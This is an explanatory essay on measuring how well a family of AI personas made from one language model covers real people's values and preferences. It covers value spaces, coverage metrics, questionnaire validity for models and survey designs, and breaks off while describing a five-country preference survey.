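# Measuring How Much of Human Values a Family of AI Personas Covers

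## What it means for a family of personas to cover human values

People who send a chatbot the same message often want different answers. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss." Some people want a reply that speaks to their faith and wishes them strength from it, while others want a secular reply, such as one saying that healing takes time. A chatbot that always replies in the same way will disappoint one group or the other.

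The language model behind the chatbot can usually produce both replies. With different instructions or some further training, the same model yields many characters, or personas, that handle a message like this differently. How much of the range of human values a family of personas made from one model covers is an empirical question. Anyone who wants to offer users a choice of personas needs to know whose values the family leaves out, as does a social scientist who uses personas in place of survey respondents.

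### How one model yields many personas

In pretraining, developers train a language model on a huge collection of books, articles, code and forum threads to predict what comes next. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that good prediction requires some representation of the people in the text. In their example, Linda asks her ex-colleague David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. A plausible continuation depends on what each of them believes and wants. A model pretrained on enough text of this sort can continue a document in a great many voices, including devout and secular ones.

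In post-training, the next stage, developers feed the model dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) to make the assistant's replies more helpful and accurate. Marks and colleagues propose that post-training mostly selects and refines a character that pretraining already made available, though they are unsure how complete this account is. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support. It reports that internal directions for character traits, extracted from early pretraining checkpoints, still steer the post-trained model, although strengthening one trait is much less than installing a full set of values.

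There are two main ways to make a persona. Prompting puts text in front of the user's message, such as "You are a hospital chaplain" or a few sample conversations, and leaves the parameters alone. Fine-tuning changes the parameters through further training on chosen examples, say a few thousand replies that chaplains wrote. (Post-training itself consists largely of fine-tuning.)

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the set of characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents. A persona's behaviour may vary with the situation, such as writing formally at work and casually to friends, but its values have to stay consistent. A prompt that produces a devout answer about bereavement and a dismissive one about prayer has changed a reply without producing a stable persona. A persona family is the set of all personas that a stated method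 and budget yield from one model.

The phrase "one base model" has two meanings. Marks and colleagues use "base model" only for a model that has gone through pretraining alone. *Model Cards*, documentation from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, uses the `base_model` field for whatever model a fine-tune came from, and its example, zephyr-7b-beta, is already a chat model. Here, a *base model* is a model after pretraining and before any training to act as an assistant. The *starting model* is the single model, base or post-trained, from which every persona in a family comes.

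The choice of starting model affects the result. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) tested how well models adapt to examples in the prompt, such as one person's earlier survey answers. Post-trained versions were significantly less accurate than their base models in 35 of 76 comparisons and more accurate in only 7. General damage to the models doesn't explain this, since post-training helped in 8 of 24 comparisons on ordinary capability tests and hurt in 2. The choice of base model also matters. Minder and colleagues added short value reflections to about 10% of the pretraining documents for one set of small models. These models ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while models trained on the reflections only late in pretraining, or never, favoured learning and creativity. All of them had the same post-training. This result concerns default priorities, so it doesn't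 show whether a good prompt could have closed the gap.

### Diversity, reach and coverage

To compare personas with people, researchers need a value space, which is a set of scales or questions that gives both a position. They can then measure three quantities, which are easy to confuse.

**Diversity** is how far the personas' answers spread out from one another, measured without any human data. *Persona Generators* (Paglieri, Cross and colleagues, 2026) uses six measures of it, including the average distance between personas, the volume of the smallest convex region that contains them all, and the radius of the largest empty region. Another, which the paper calls "coverage", measures how much of the space of possible questionnaire answers the personas fill, whether or not any real person would give those answers.

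**Reach** is the set of positions that some persona could attain, including personas nobody has made yet. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, borrow the definition from control theory. Let $x_0$ be the opening prompt, $\mathcal{U}$ the set of interventions a user or developer may apply, and $y_t$ the measured output after $t$ turns. The reachable set is

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t=y\}.$$

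The reachable set depends heavily on $\mathcal{U}$. A family built from one-line prompts and a family built by fine-tuning have different reachable sets, even with the same starting model. Cheng and colleagues also distinguish reachability from two stronger properties. Controllability requires that the same outputs be reachable from every opening prompt. Calibration requires the output to follow the control setting, so that a request for a slightly more religious reply gets one.

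Any collection of personas is only a sample of those a model can produce, so a narrow collection may not mean that the model's range is narrow. Zhang and colleagues independently sampled sets of four replies to everyday prompts from 21 models. On average, only 15% of the sets contained a reply that leaned towards traditional values. When a single prompt asked for four replies representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%, so the models could write traditional replies that independent sampling rarely produced. Raising the temperature, a setting for the randomness of word choice, did not reliably widen the range of values in the replies.

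**Coverage** is the share of real people who have at least one persona close enough to them. With people at positions $h_1,\dots,h_n$, personas at $p_1,\dots,p_k$, a distance $d$ and a tolerance $\varepsilon$,

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : \min_j d(h_i,p_j)\le\varepsilon\,\}.$$

A made-up example shows how much these quantities can differ. People are placed on a scale from 0 (wants a wholly secular reply to the message about a loss) to 10 (wants a wholly religious one), and a person is covered if some persona lies within 1 point of them. In a divided town, ten people stand at 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 7, 7, 8, 8 and 8. In a town that mostly agrees, ten people stand at 2, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8 and 8.

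| Personas at | Average distance between personas | Coverage, divided town | Coverage, agreeing town |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 5, 10 | 6.7 | 10% | 20% |
| 6.5, 7, 7.5 | 0.7 | 50% | 90% |
| 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5, 10 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% |

The family with personas at 0, 5 and 10 is ten times as diverse as the one bunched around 7, but it misses nearly everybody. The bunched family serves nine people in ten where people agree. Adding personas at 2.5 and 7.5 to the wide family lowers its average diversity but raises its coverage to 100%. If the starting model could already reach the whole scale, then the wide family covered few people because its personas were badly chosen, and training the model more would have been the wrong remedy.

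Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, make the same two points in general terms: many different answers don't guarantee coverage of positions that people hold, and a concentrated set of answers can be right for a population in strong agreement. *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012), which draws on findings from 82 countries, reports that the average value priorities of most societal groups follow a similar order, but that individuals differ substantially. A narrow family with a persona at each group's average could therefore match every group and still be far from many of the people in those groups.

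Coverage also ignores how common a position is, except that it counts the people who hold it. One well-placed persona can cover one person or a thousand. Paglieri and colleagues defend this focus on range for stress tests, where rare users with extreme behaviour often cause the failures that matter. They add that a population of personas with full range can later be resampled to match any desired frequencies, but resampling can't add a missing position.

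### Three kinds of pluralism

Range and frequency belong to different goals, which researchers studying AI and disagreement have named. *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a roadmap for AI systems that serve people with differing values, defines three kinds of pluralism.

*Overton pluralism* means that the model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, as a set or within one response. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if significant parts of the population would agree with it. The grieving user would get a reply that offers both religious and secular comfort. Somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and deciding carelessly produces false balance.

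*Steerable pluralism* means that the model faithfully reflects a given perspective on request. Formally, for a question $x$ and an attribute $a$ from a chosen set $A$, the response $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ is consistent with $a$. For example, a user who asks for a religious reply gets one that a religious person would recognise. A broad label like "Catholic" can produce stereotypes that ignore the differences among the people it describes.

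*Distributional pluralism* means that the model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does. If 60% of a country would give the religious reply, the model gives it 60% of the time. Such a model also repeats harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. It can match the population overall while making large errors about the groups within it. In a hypothetical case from Wu and Bodhwani, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall rate of 50%.

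A persona family faces a test of steerable pluralism first of all, since each persona is an attempt to steer the starting model to some position and hold it there. Sorensen and colleagues take the set $A$ of perspectives as given, though. Coverage asks whether $A$ is wide enough for the people concerned, and that question comes from Overton pluralism, with the whole family in place of the single response. Wu and Bodhwani express it with two fractions. If $O_H$ is the set of viewpoints that people support and $O_M$ the set that the system produces,

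$$\text{coverage}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_H|},\qquad \text{validity}=\frac{|O_M\cap O_H|}{|O_M|}.$$

Validity stops a system from scoring well by producing every view imaginable. Its counterpart for a persona family is the in-support rate, the share of personas that fall within the range of measured human positions. The test does not measure distributional pluralism. Including three religious personas in a list of twelve does not imply that a quarter of the population is religious unless someone assigns weights to the personas.

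### Values and preferences

So far "what people want" has meant both values and preferences. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. Schwartz (2022) adds that most actions bear on several values at once, so people are guided by the trade-off among them. A preference is narrower, and here means which of several answers a person picks. A devout woman may rank tradition above nearly every other value and still pick a secular answer because she doesn't want to hear about God from a machine.

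Alignment research, the work of making AI systems act on human intentions and values, tends to treat values and preferences as the same thing. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79% never define values and 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them. The second figure is more reliable, because the annotators agreed fairly well on whether a paper relied on preferences but only modestly better than chance on whether it defined values. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that a ranking of options leaves out the meaning of the values behind it, and that some values may not be comparable on one scale.

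*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides direct evidence that picks reflect more than what people call important. It analysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people stated how much seven qualities of AI responses mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses. Length, formatting and refusal wording, which the survey never mentioned, were associated with the ratings at least as strongly as text measures of the qualities it did ask about. Stated priorities were still informative, since people who put a quality first tended to favour models that *other* participants perceived as strong on it. The study can't settle how far values and picks diverge, because most of the seven qualities, such as factuality and fluency, are not values in Schwartz's sense. But it shows that people can prefer a longer or tidier answer for reasons unrelated to their values.

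A persona family can therefore pass one test and fail the other. It may include a persona whose priorities nearly match a given user's but whose replies that user dislikes, or a popular persona whose values hardly anyone shares. A coverage figure means little unless readers know which of the two it measures.

To measure coverage, researchers first choose a value space and collect the positions of a sample of real people in it. Next, they map which positions in that space prompting and fine-tuning can reach from the starting model, and check that the resulting personas keep their values outside the test. Then they compute coverage. Finally, because no user will browse hundreds of personas, they pick a small menu and use voting theory to test whether a sizeable group of users would prefer a persona that isn't on it.

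## Choosing how to describe values so that people and personas can be compared

One scale, from wholly secular to wholly religious replies, was enough to describe the two imaginary towns. Real value spaces have between two and several thousand dimensions, and the same personas can cover nearly everybody in one space but hardly anybody in another. Most researchers choose among six kinds of space.

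| Value space | Position of a person or persona | A suitable distance | Example item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's basic values | Ten scores, each the average of a few ratings | Straight-line (Euclidean) distance between centred scores | How much are you like someone who wants to be loyal to friends? (1–6) |
| Inglehart–Welzel dimensions | Two scores | Straight-line distance on the map | How important is God in your life? (1–10) |
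| Moral foundations | Five scores | Straight-line distance | When you judge right and wrong, how relevant is it whether someone suffered emotionally? (0–5) |
| Raw survey items | One answer per question | Average gap between answers | How important are friends in your life? (four options) |
| Text embedding | A long list of numbers computed from free text | Cosine distance, based on the angle between two lists | What would you tell a friend who has lost a parent? |
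| Latent dimensions | A few weights estimated from many choices | Share of answer pairs on which predicted choices differ | Which of these two replies to "I'm struggling with a loss" do you prefer? |

### What each space leaves out

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes ten values by the goal each expresses: self-direction, stimulation (novelty and excitement), hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence (the welfare of people one knows well) and universalism (the welfare of all people and of nature). He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as power and achievement are compatible because the same actions serve both, while opposites such as stimulation and tradition tend to conflict. Two dimensions summarise the circle. One runs from openness to change to conservation, and the other from self-enhancement to self-transcendence.

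The European Social Survey measures the ten values with 21 short portraits of people. Respondents rate from 1 to 6 how much each portrait is like them, and each value's score is the average of two or three ratings. GESIS, a German social-science institute that documents the portraits in full, recommends centring the scores, which means subtracting a respondent's average over all 21 ratings from each of the ten. Suppose one woman rates the three universalism portraits 6 and all the others 5, while another rates those three 4 and the others 3. The Euclidean distance between their raw scores is 6.3, but their centred scores are identical. Centring removes this difference on the assumption that it reflects a habit of using high or low numbers. But perhaps the second woman cares less about everything, and Borg and Bardi, who compared raw and centred ratings, showed that people's average ratings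 can be meaningful.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel condensed the World Values Survey, a series of interviews in dozens of countries, into a map with two axes. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) calls these axes sacred versus secular and obedient versus emancipative. The map can separate a devout village from a secular city, but it doesn't measure ambition, generosity or appetite for risk. *GYROval* tested twenty models on the two axes with 224 new two-option scenarios. Changing the role, topic, language or randomness setting moved some scores by more than 20% of the scale but left the models in much the same order. A stable order is enough for ranking models, but coverage depends on absolute positions, and a shift that large could decide whether a persona counts as close to somebody. The scenarios also can't yield a coverage figure yet, because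 no people have answered them.

The questionnaire based on moral foundations theory scores people on how much weight they give to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These categories suit moral disputes but leave out goals such as pleasure, success or independence. There is also little evidence that the questionnaire works on language models. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) cites a test on two older models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-4, that found reasonable validity but low reliability.

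Raw survey items require no theory about which questions belong together. With ordered options, a researcher can rescale "very important" to 1 and "not at all important" to 0 and average the gaps. A persona may answer the same question differently each time, in which case a better measure is total variation distance,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_y |P(y)-Q(y)|,$$

where $P(y)$ and $Q(y)$ are the probabilities of answer $y$. For a person with one fixed answer, this equals the chance that the persona gives a different one. When $P$ describes a whole group, a small distance can conceal a missing answer. Wu and Bodhwani imagine a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% over three answers and a model that splits 70%, 30% and 0%. The distance is only 0.1, yet the model never gives the answer that one person in ten chose. Raw items also weight each topic by its number of questions. With forty questions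 on politics and two on friendship, two people with the same politics look alike however differently they treat their friends.

A text embedding is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a model computes from a passage, with similar passages getting similar lists. People can describe their values in their own words, but the embedding also reflects topic, length and style. "I would let my daughter marry outside our faith" and "I would never let my daughter marry outside our faith" may get similar embeddings because they differ by only one word. Axes with a known meaning reduce this problem. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, had a small model act out the opposite ends of 385 trait scales, such as joyful and miserable, and turned the differences in its internal activations into axes. The pattern of which traits go together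 closely matched the pattern in millions of human ratings of fictional characters (r = 0.77). These axes describe personality, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for values.

Latent dimensions come from choices. A typical model says that person $i$ picks answer $a$ over answer $b$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(u_i\cdot(v_a-v_b)\big),$$

where $u_i$ holds the person's weights, $v_a$ and $v_b$ hold the features of the two answers, and $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An algorithm estimates all of these from the choices. The weights have no natural units: doubling one weight for everybody and halving the matching feature of every answer leaves each prediction unchanged but moves people further apart. It is therefore safer to compare predicted choices than weights. Wu and Bodhwani add that a dimension that predicts choices well need not correspond to any value,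 and they recommend checking that it survives resampling and carries over to new questions. People also can't choose a reply that nobody offered them, so a narrow set of answers makes their preferences look narrow.

A space built from what users want in an answer may not represent their values at all. *DiverValue-Bench* (Liang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses seven qualities of answers from PRISM, such as fluency and factuality, as its "value dimensions". A devout user and an atheist who both want fluent, factual answers can have the same position in that space.

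### Two scales, ten scales and the region people occupy

Here are two made-up personas, rated from 1 to 6 on Schwartz's values. Their ratings are the same on the four values not shown, including a 3 on conformity.

| | Self-direction | Stimulation | Security | Tradition | Universalism | Benevolence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona A | 6 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Persona B | 3 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |

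Personas A and B both average 4 on openness to change (self-direction and stimulation), 3 on conservation (security, conformity and tradition) and 5 on self-transcendence (universalism and benevolence). They have the same scores on the two summary dimensions, so a researcher who measured coverage on those alone could delete either persona without losing any. But they are $\sqrt{4\cdot3^2+2\cdot2^2}\approx6.6$ apart on all ten values. Persona A is independent, cautious and indifferent to custom, while B likes adventure and keeps the family traditions, so the same people are unlikely to want both.

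Adding scales never reduces the Euclidean distance between a person and a persona, so coverage at a fixed tolerance can only fall or stay the same. A gap of 1 point on every scale gives a distance of 1.4 with two scales and 3.2 with ten. Dividing the distance by the square root of the number of scales removes this increase, but close matches still become rarer as scales are added. If a persona has an even chance of matching someone on each scale, and the scales are independent, it has a 25% chance of matching on both of two scales and a 0.1% chance of matching on all ten.

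With five levels per scale, a grid has 25 cells for two scales and $5^{10}=9{,}765{,}625$ for ten. Even if each of the roughly 95,000 respondents in the seventh wave of the World Values Survey occupied a different cell, they would fill less than 1% of the grid. Real people fill much less because their values are correlated. In the German data that GESIS reports, the estimated correlation is .98 between power and achievement and .92 between conformity and tradition, so very few people value power highly and achievement not at all. If the two values in each pair never differed by more than one level, 2.6 million cells would still remain.

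No sample of people could fill such a grid, so a persona family shouldn't be expected to fill it either. A family shouldn't score lower for lacking personas in cells that contain no people. It should be measured against the region that people occupy, which a researcher can represent with the sampled people themselves instead of a grid. However, if the sample is small, a region that looks empty may belong to a rare group that the survey missed.

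### Five types of people, and where models fall

In *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues mapped this region using the same 95,000 respondents. The World Values Survey doesn't contain Schwartz's portraits, so five language models labelled each of 242 survey questions with the Schwartz values it bears on, and a majority vote decided the labels. A respondent's score on a value is the average of their answers to its questions, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The researchers then ran hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups, on 20,000 respondents. They settled on five types and assigned each remaining respondent the type of their nearest neighbour in that subsample.

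They put the questions to 106 models, each in 625 variations of situation, and published a detailed profile for 22. The last column shows how many of those 22 were nearest to each type.

| Type | Share of respondents | Models nearest to it |
|---|---|---|
| Curious Idealist | 37.1% | 0 |
| Quiet Conformist | 24.4% | 6 |
| Conventional Authority | 14.4% | 6 |
| Driven Achiever | 13.7% | 0 |
| Dynamic Challenger | 10.5% | 10 |

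Nine of the twelve closed models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were closest to the rarest type, the Dynamic Challenger, whose members score high on stimulation, power and self-direction. No model was closest to either of the two types that together make up half of the respondents.

However, even the country nearest to a model can be far from it. The average distance between people in the study was 0.527, and 20 of the 22 models were further than that from the average respondent. GPT-5 was 0.974 away and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1.505. The researchers also compared each model's distribution of answers with each country's, using a distance that counts differences in both average and spread. By this measure, the largest distance between two countries was 0.484, and most models were further than that from even their closest country. About 92% of the squared distance came from the difference in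 averages. A model can be far from every country's average and still be close to some individuals, so none of these figures measures coverage.

I would put more trust in the general finding, that default models bunch together away from most people, than in the five types.

The value labels are questionable. All five labelling models assigned the question about the importance of friends to stimulation and conformity, whereas Schwartz's own scale counts loyalty to friends as benevolence. The text describes Curious Idealists as high in stimulation and self-direction, but a table lists power, universalism and conformity as their leading values. Quiet Conformists score low on everything, but the scoring formula doesn't centre the ratings, so some of them may score low only because they avoid high ratings. The models tested had no assigned personas, so their bunching together doesn't show how widely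 a persona family could spread.

### Whether human questionnaires are valid for models

Psychologists designed these questionnaires for people, and a scale that measures one thing in people may measure another in a model. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested 56 models on personality and risk. Their method needs items that point in opposite directions, such as "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" for neuroticism. If $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $R_f$ the average answer to forward items and $R_r$ the average answer to reversed ones, then

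$$\text{trait}=m+\tfrac12(R_f-R_r),\qquad \text{bias}=\tfrac12(R_f+R_r)-m.$$

On a scale from 1 to 5, a person who answers 4 to a forward item and 2 to its reversed version has a trait score of 4 and no bias. A model that answers 4 to both has a trait score of 3, the midpoint, and a bias of 1. With forward items alone, both would score 4. Bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models and 9–16% of the variation between people. It was weaker in the proprietary models but still present.

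Those results concern different models, and personas made from one model might differ more in content. Still, newer models have related problems. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of models as synthetic survey respondents, found that people gave extreme answers 27% of the time, compared with 2.4% for GPT-5.4 mini and at most 19.6% for specialised decision models. Every model also separated statements from their opposites less sharply than people did. A persona that avoids the ends of the scale will look far from anyone who uses them, and a researcher could mistake this answering style for a gap in coverage.

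Schwartz's 21 portraits are all worded so that agreement means endorsing the value, so the formula above can't be applied to them. Centring each respondent's ratings removes a constant tendency to agree, because that tendency adds the same amount to every rating, but it doesn't correct for compression of the ratings into a narrower range. Comparing only the order of the ten values avoids both problems, but it ignores how strongly someone puts one value above another.

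Scales with different names may also overlap in models. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) reports that a single component accounted for 47.1% of the variation between 50 models across 45 questionnaires. This may be partly because, as Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, the items make it so obvious what they measure that a model can recognise it and give the socially desirable answer. When the team reworded items to disguise what they measured, models answered items about the same value less consistently. The Schwartz questionnaire did predict which replies people found similar to their own thinking, so its items are informative about people.

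One response is to write new questions for models, as *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) does. That may work for comparing models, but measuring coverage also requires questions that people can answer. A better response is that coverage is a weaker claim than a psychological profile. A persona only has to answer as a person does on questions where people differ, and separate tests can check whether it behaves accordingly. Researchers can also check whether a family's answers reproduce Schwartz's circle, in which higher scores on one value go with higher scores on its neighbours and lower scores on its opposites. Didenko and colleagues cite work that recovered the circle from models' answers under some prompts but not others.

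Another worry is that instruments from Western research omit values that matter elsewhere. Schwartz replies that researchers in 18 countries added items they thought might be missing, and the analysis revealed no further basic value. He accepts that no test can prove the list complete. Religion seems poorly covered, since only one of the 21 portraits mentions it, and that one also covers family customs. Two people who want opposite replies to the grieving user could easily get the same tradition score. Equal scores may also mean different things in different countries. Didenko and colleagues cite an analysis in which most of the emancipative-values index failed a test of equivalence across countries, though Welzel and others consider such tests too strict.

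### Choosing a space and reporting the result

A few rules follow.

1. Choose a space that separates people who want different replies. Respondents who picked different replies to the same message should lie further apart, on average, than those who picked the same one. If they don't, the space lacks something that matters for this use.
2. Give people and personas the same questions, with the same wording, options and scoring. This excludes any instrument without human data on individuals.
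3. Use items that point in both directions where they exist, and present the options in both orders. In *GYROval*, the answer that raises the score came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where a word-based check could identify it, so a model with a habit of picking the second option would look more secular and emancipative than it is.
4. Fix the space, the distance, the centring and the tolerance before scoring any persona. Otherwise it is too easy to keep the combination with the best number.
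5. Set the tolerance in human terms, for example as the typical distance between one person's answers on two occasions.

Studies should report results in at least two spaces, preferably one based on values and one on choices between replies. These results shouldn't be averaged because, as Didenko and colleagues point out, scores from different frameworks have no common scale. Counting the people matched in each space is more useful. Suppose that out of 1,000 people, 600 have a persona close to them on Schwartz's values, 500 have one close to them in their choices, and 350 have both. Then 250 people have a persona with the right priorities but none whose replies they would choose, so the personas' replies may need rewriting. Another 150 like some persona's replies, but no persona shares their values. The remaining 250 have no match in either space, and the search for new personas should start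 with them.

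## Collecting real people's preferences and finding what default models leave out

Once researchers have chosen a value space, they need to find where real people fall in it. For values, an existing source such as the World Values Survey may be enough. Preferences between chatbot replies usually require new data, because older surveys don't cover them. How researchers ask about these preferences matters a great deal.

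### Ways of asking

The simplest method is to show people several replies and ask which one they prefer. This is quick and easy to understand, but picking the best of four replies gives only three comparisons, one between the winner and each of the others. Asking for the worst reply as well gives five of the six possible comparisons. It also identifies replies that somebody can't stand, which is useful to know before offering a persona to the public.

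In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, hold 8,011 conversations with 21 models. Each participant typed an opening message, saw replies from up to four models and rated each one on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people wouldn't anchor on their earlier scores. Researchers can turn ratings into rankings but not the reverse, because rankings don't show how strongly somebody prefers one reply to another. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that rating is more demanding than ranking, which adds noise, and that scores are hard to compare between people, because two people who like a reply equally may score it 70 and 50.

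In PRISM's survey of stated priorities, which Chen and colleagues analysed, participants rated factuality, fluency and helpfulness between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average, with little disagreement. Their average rating for whether a chatbot should reflect the user's own values was only 54, and individual ratings varied widely, so a choice of personas matters much more to some people than to others.

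A third approach is to let people write their own answers and vote on one another's, so that the range of opinions comes from the participants rather than from a model. This takes more effort, and each person can vote on only a small share of the answers, so most of the possible votes are missing.

Finally, a survey can adapt to the respondent. After each answer, software picks the question whose predicted answers differ most across the remaining candidate profiles. If every answer were perfectly reliable and halved the candidates, ten yes-or-no questions would single out one profile among 1,000. Real answers are less reliable, so more questions are needed. A bigger concern for coverage is that the software can only choose between profiles it already has, which usually come from earlier respondents. Someone with an unusual combination of values will get questions designed for other people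 and be matched to the closest existing profile, even if it fits poorly. Asking everyone a few fixed questions, including an open-ended one, reduces this risk.

### Telling an unserved preference from an inconsistent answer

People don't always give the same answer twice. If a man picks a religious reply that no current persona would write, he may want such replies and rarely get them, or he may have picked this one on a whim.

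A random-utility model describes both possibilities. It assumes that a person's liking for answer $a$ at a given moment is $u_a+e_a$, where $u_a$ is stable and $e_a$ is a random fluctuation, and that the person picks the answer with the highest total. If the fluctuations are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the chance of picking $a$ from a set of answers $S$ is

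$$P(a\mid S)=\frac{e^{u_a}}{\sum_{b\in S}e^{u_b}}.$$

With only two answers, this becomes the Bradley–Terry model,

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_a-u_b)}}.$$

A gap of 1 between the two utilities means the person picks the better answer 73% of the time, and a gap of 3 means 95%.

The probability of each pick depends only on the differences between utilities. Adding 10 to every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a researcher can't tell from picks alone whether someone likes every reply or dislikes them all. Suppose three people see four secular replies to "I'm struggling with a loss", and the researcher later adds a religious one.

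| Respondent | Utility of each secular reply | Utility of the religious reply | Chance of picking each secular reply from the first four | Chance of picking the religious reply once it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy with anything | 3 | 3 | 25% | 20% |
| Wants a religious reply | 0 | 3 | 25% | 83% |
| Clicks at random | – | – | 25% | 20% |

With the first four replies, all three people produce the same data. A researcher who saw only those picks might conclude that the second person has no preference, when none of the four replies was what that person wanted.

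Adding the religious reply helps, but showing it once isn't enough. Suppose 100 people in 1,000 want a religious reply and the other 900 behave like the first or third respondent. About 83 of the 100 will pick it, but so will 180 of the 900, so more than two-thirds of the picks come from people with no particular wish for it. If the researcher asks three times, about 58 of the 100 pick the religious reply every time, compared with 7 of the 900. In practice, fitting the model to all the answers is better than requiring three out of three, which here would discard 42 people who want a religious reply.

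Repeats also show how much people differ from one another. If person $i$ picks the religious reply over a secular one with probability $p_i$, and the average of these probabilities is $m$, then the expected share of people who answer the same way twice is

$$1-2m(1-m)+2\,\mathrm{Var}(p_i).$$

When half of all picks are religious, 50% agreement between each person's repeated answers is what we would see if everyone flipped a coin, and 100% means the population consists of two firm camps. A single round of answers would look the same in both cases. Wu and Bodhwani likewise recommend repeated observations to separate disagreement between people from change within a person.

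The inconsistency can be large. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared the same pairs of chatbot answers again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 73.9% of the time when they had first rated it "much better", but only 58.6% of the time when they had rated it "slightly better". Choosing at random would give at most 50%. The exact percentages are unreliable with only ten people, but a survey that treats every slight preference as firm will probably find many groups that don't exist.

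*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes an easier check that doesn't require repeating questions. It measures how much one annotator's ratings vary across at least five prompts on the same theme. High variation may mean that the annotator has no real opinion, made one up on the spot or misread the scale. But different prompts on one theme can also deserve different ratings, so repeating the exact same question gives less ambiguous evidence.

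*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) has a good template for such repeats, although its annotators judged how similar two responses were, not which they preferred. They saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, which makes the earlier answer harder to remember, and in reverse order, which exposes a habit of favouring one side. Some other pairs consisted of two identical responses. Of the 48 judgments on these, 46 gave the maximum similarity score and none fell below 4 out of 5, so the annotators were evidently paying attention. A preference survey could use the same design and add a "none of these" option to distinguish people who like everything from people who like nothing.

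### How many people to ask

Careful questions are no use if nobody with the unserved preference takes part. If a share $p$ of the population belongs to some group, a random sample of $n$ people contains at least one member with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 1% group and a 95% chance,

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99}\approx 298.1,$$

so the sample needs 299 people. As a rule of thumb, the answer is about $3/p$, which gives roughly 3,000 people for a group of one in a thousand.

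One member is rarely enough, since a single odd answer looks like a mistake. A 95% chance of including at least five members of a 1% group takes about 915 people. These figures assume that everyone is equally likely to take part. If members of the group are half as likely to respond as other people, the sample needed for a 95% chance of including even one of them doubles from about 300 to about 600. And if a group can't respond, say because the survey is only in English, no sample size will include them.

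The important sample size is the number of people who answer the same question, which can be far smaller than the total number of participants. In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts, so the dataset generally has one person's ratings for each prompt. It covers a great variety of people and topics, but it can't show how 300 people would divide over the same four replies.

### What people in five countries chose, and what 21 models wrote

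Zhang and colleagues designed a survey that allows this kind of comparison. They started with a pilot of about 200 people in each of five countries on Remesh, a platform where participants write answers and vote on each other's. People who liked none of the prepared replies could describe a better one, and for four more prompts, everyone described the reply they would want. Of the four value dimensions the team considered, the two from Inglehart and Welzel's map best distinguished people's preferences.

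YouGov then recruited nationally representative samples of 3,000 adults in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", so about 1,000 people in each country saw each prompt. Each prompt came with four short replies, all written by Llama 3.3 70B. One was the model's default reply. The researchers selected the other three by hand, two from opposite ends of a value dimension and one balanced between them. Professional translators produced the versions in other languages.

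About 70% of the study's reply sets varied along one of the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, traditional versus secular-rational values and survival versus self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first, while self-expression values emphasize autonomy, tolerance and a say in decisions. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression reply scored 1, the balanced reply 0.5, and the traditional or survival reply 0. Each person's position on a dimension was the average score of their choices on it.

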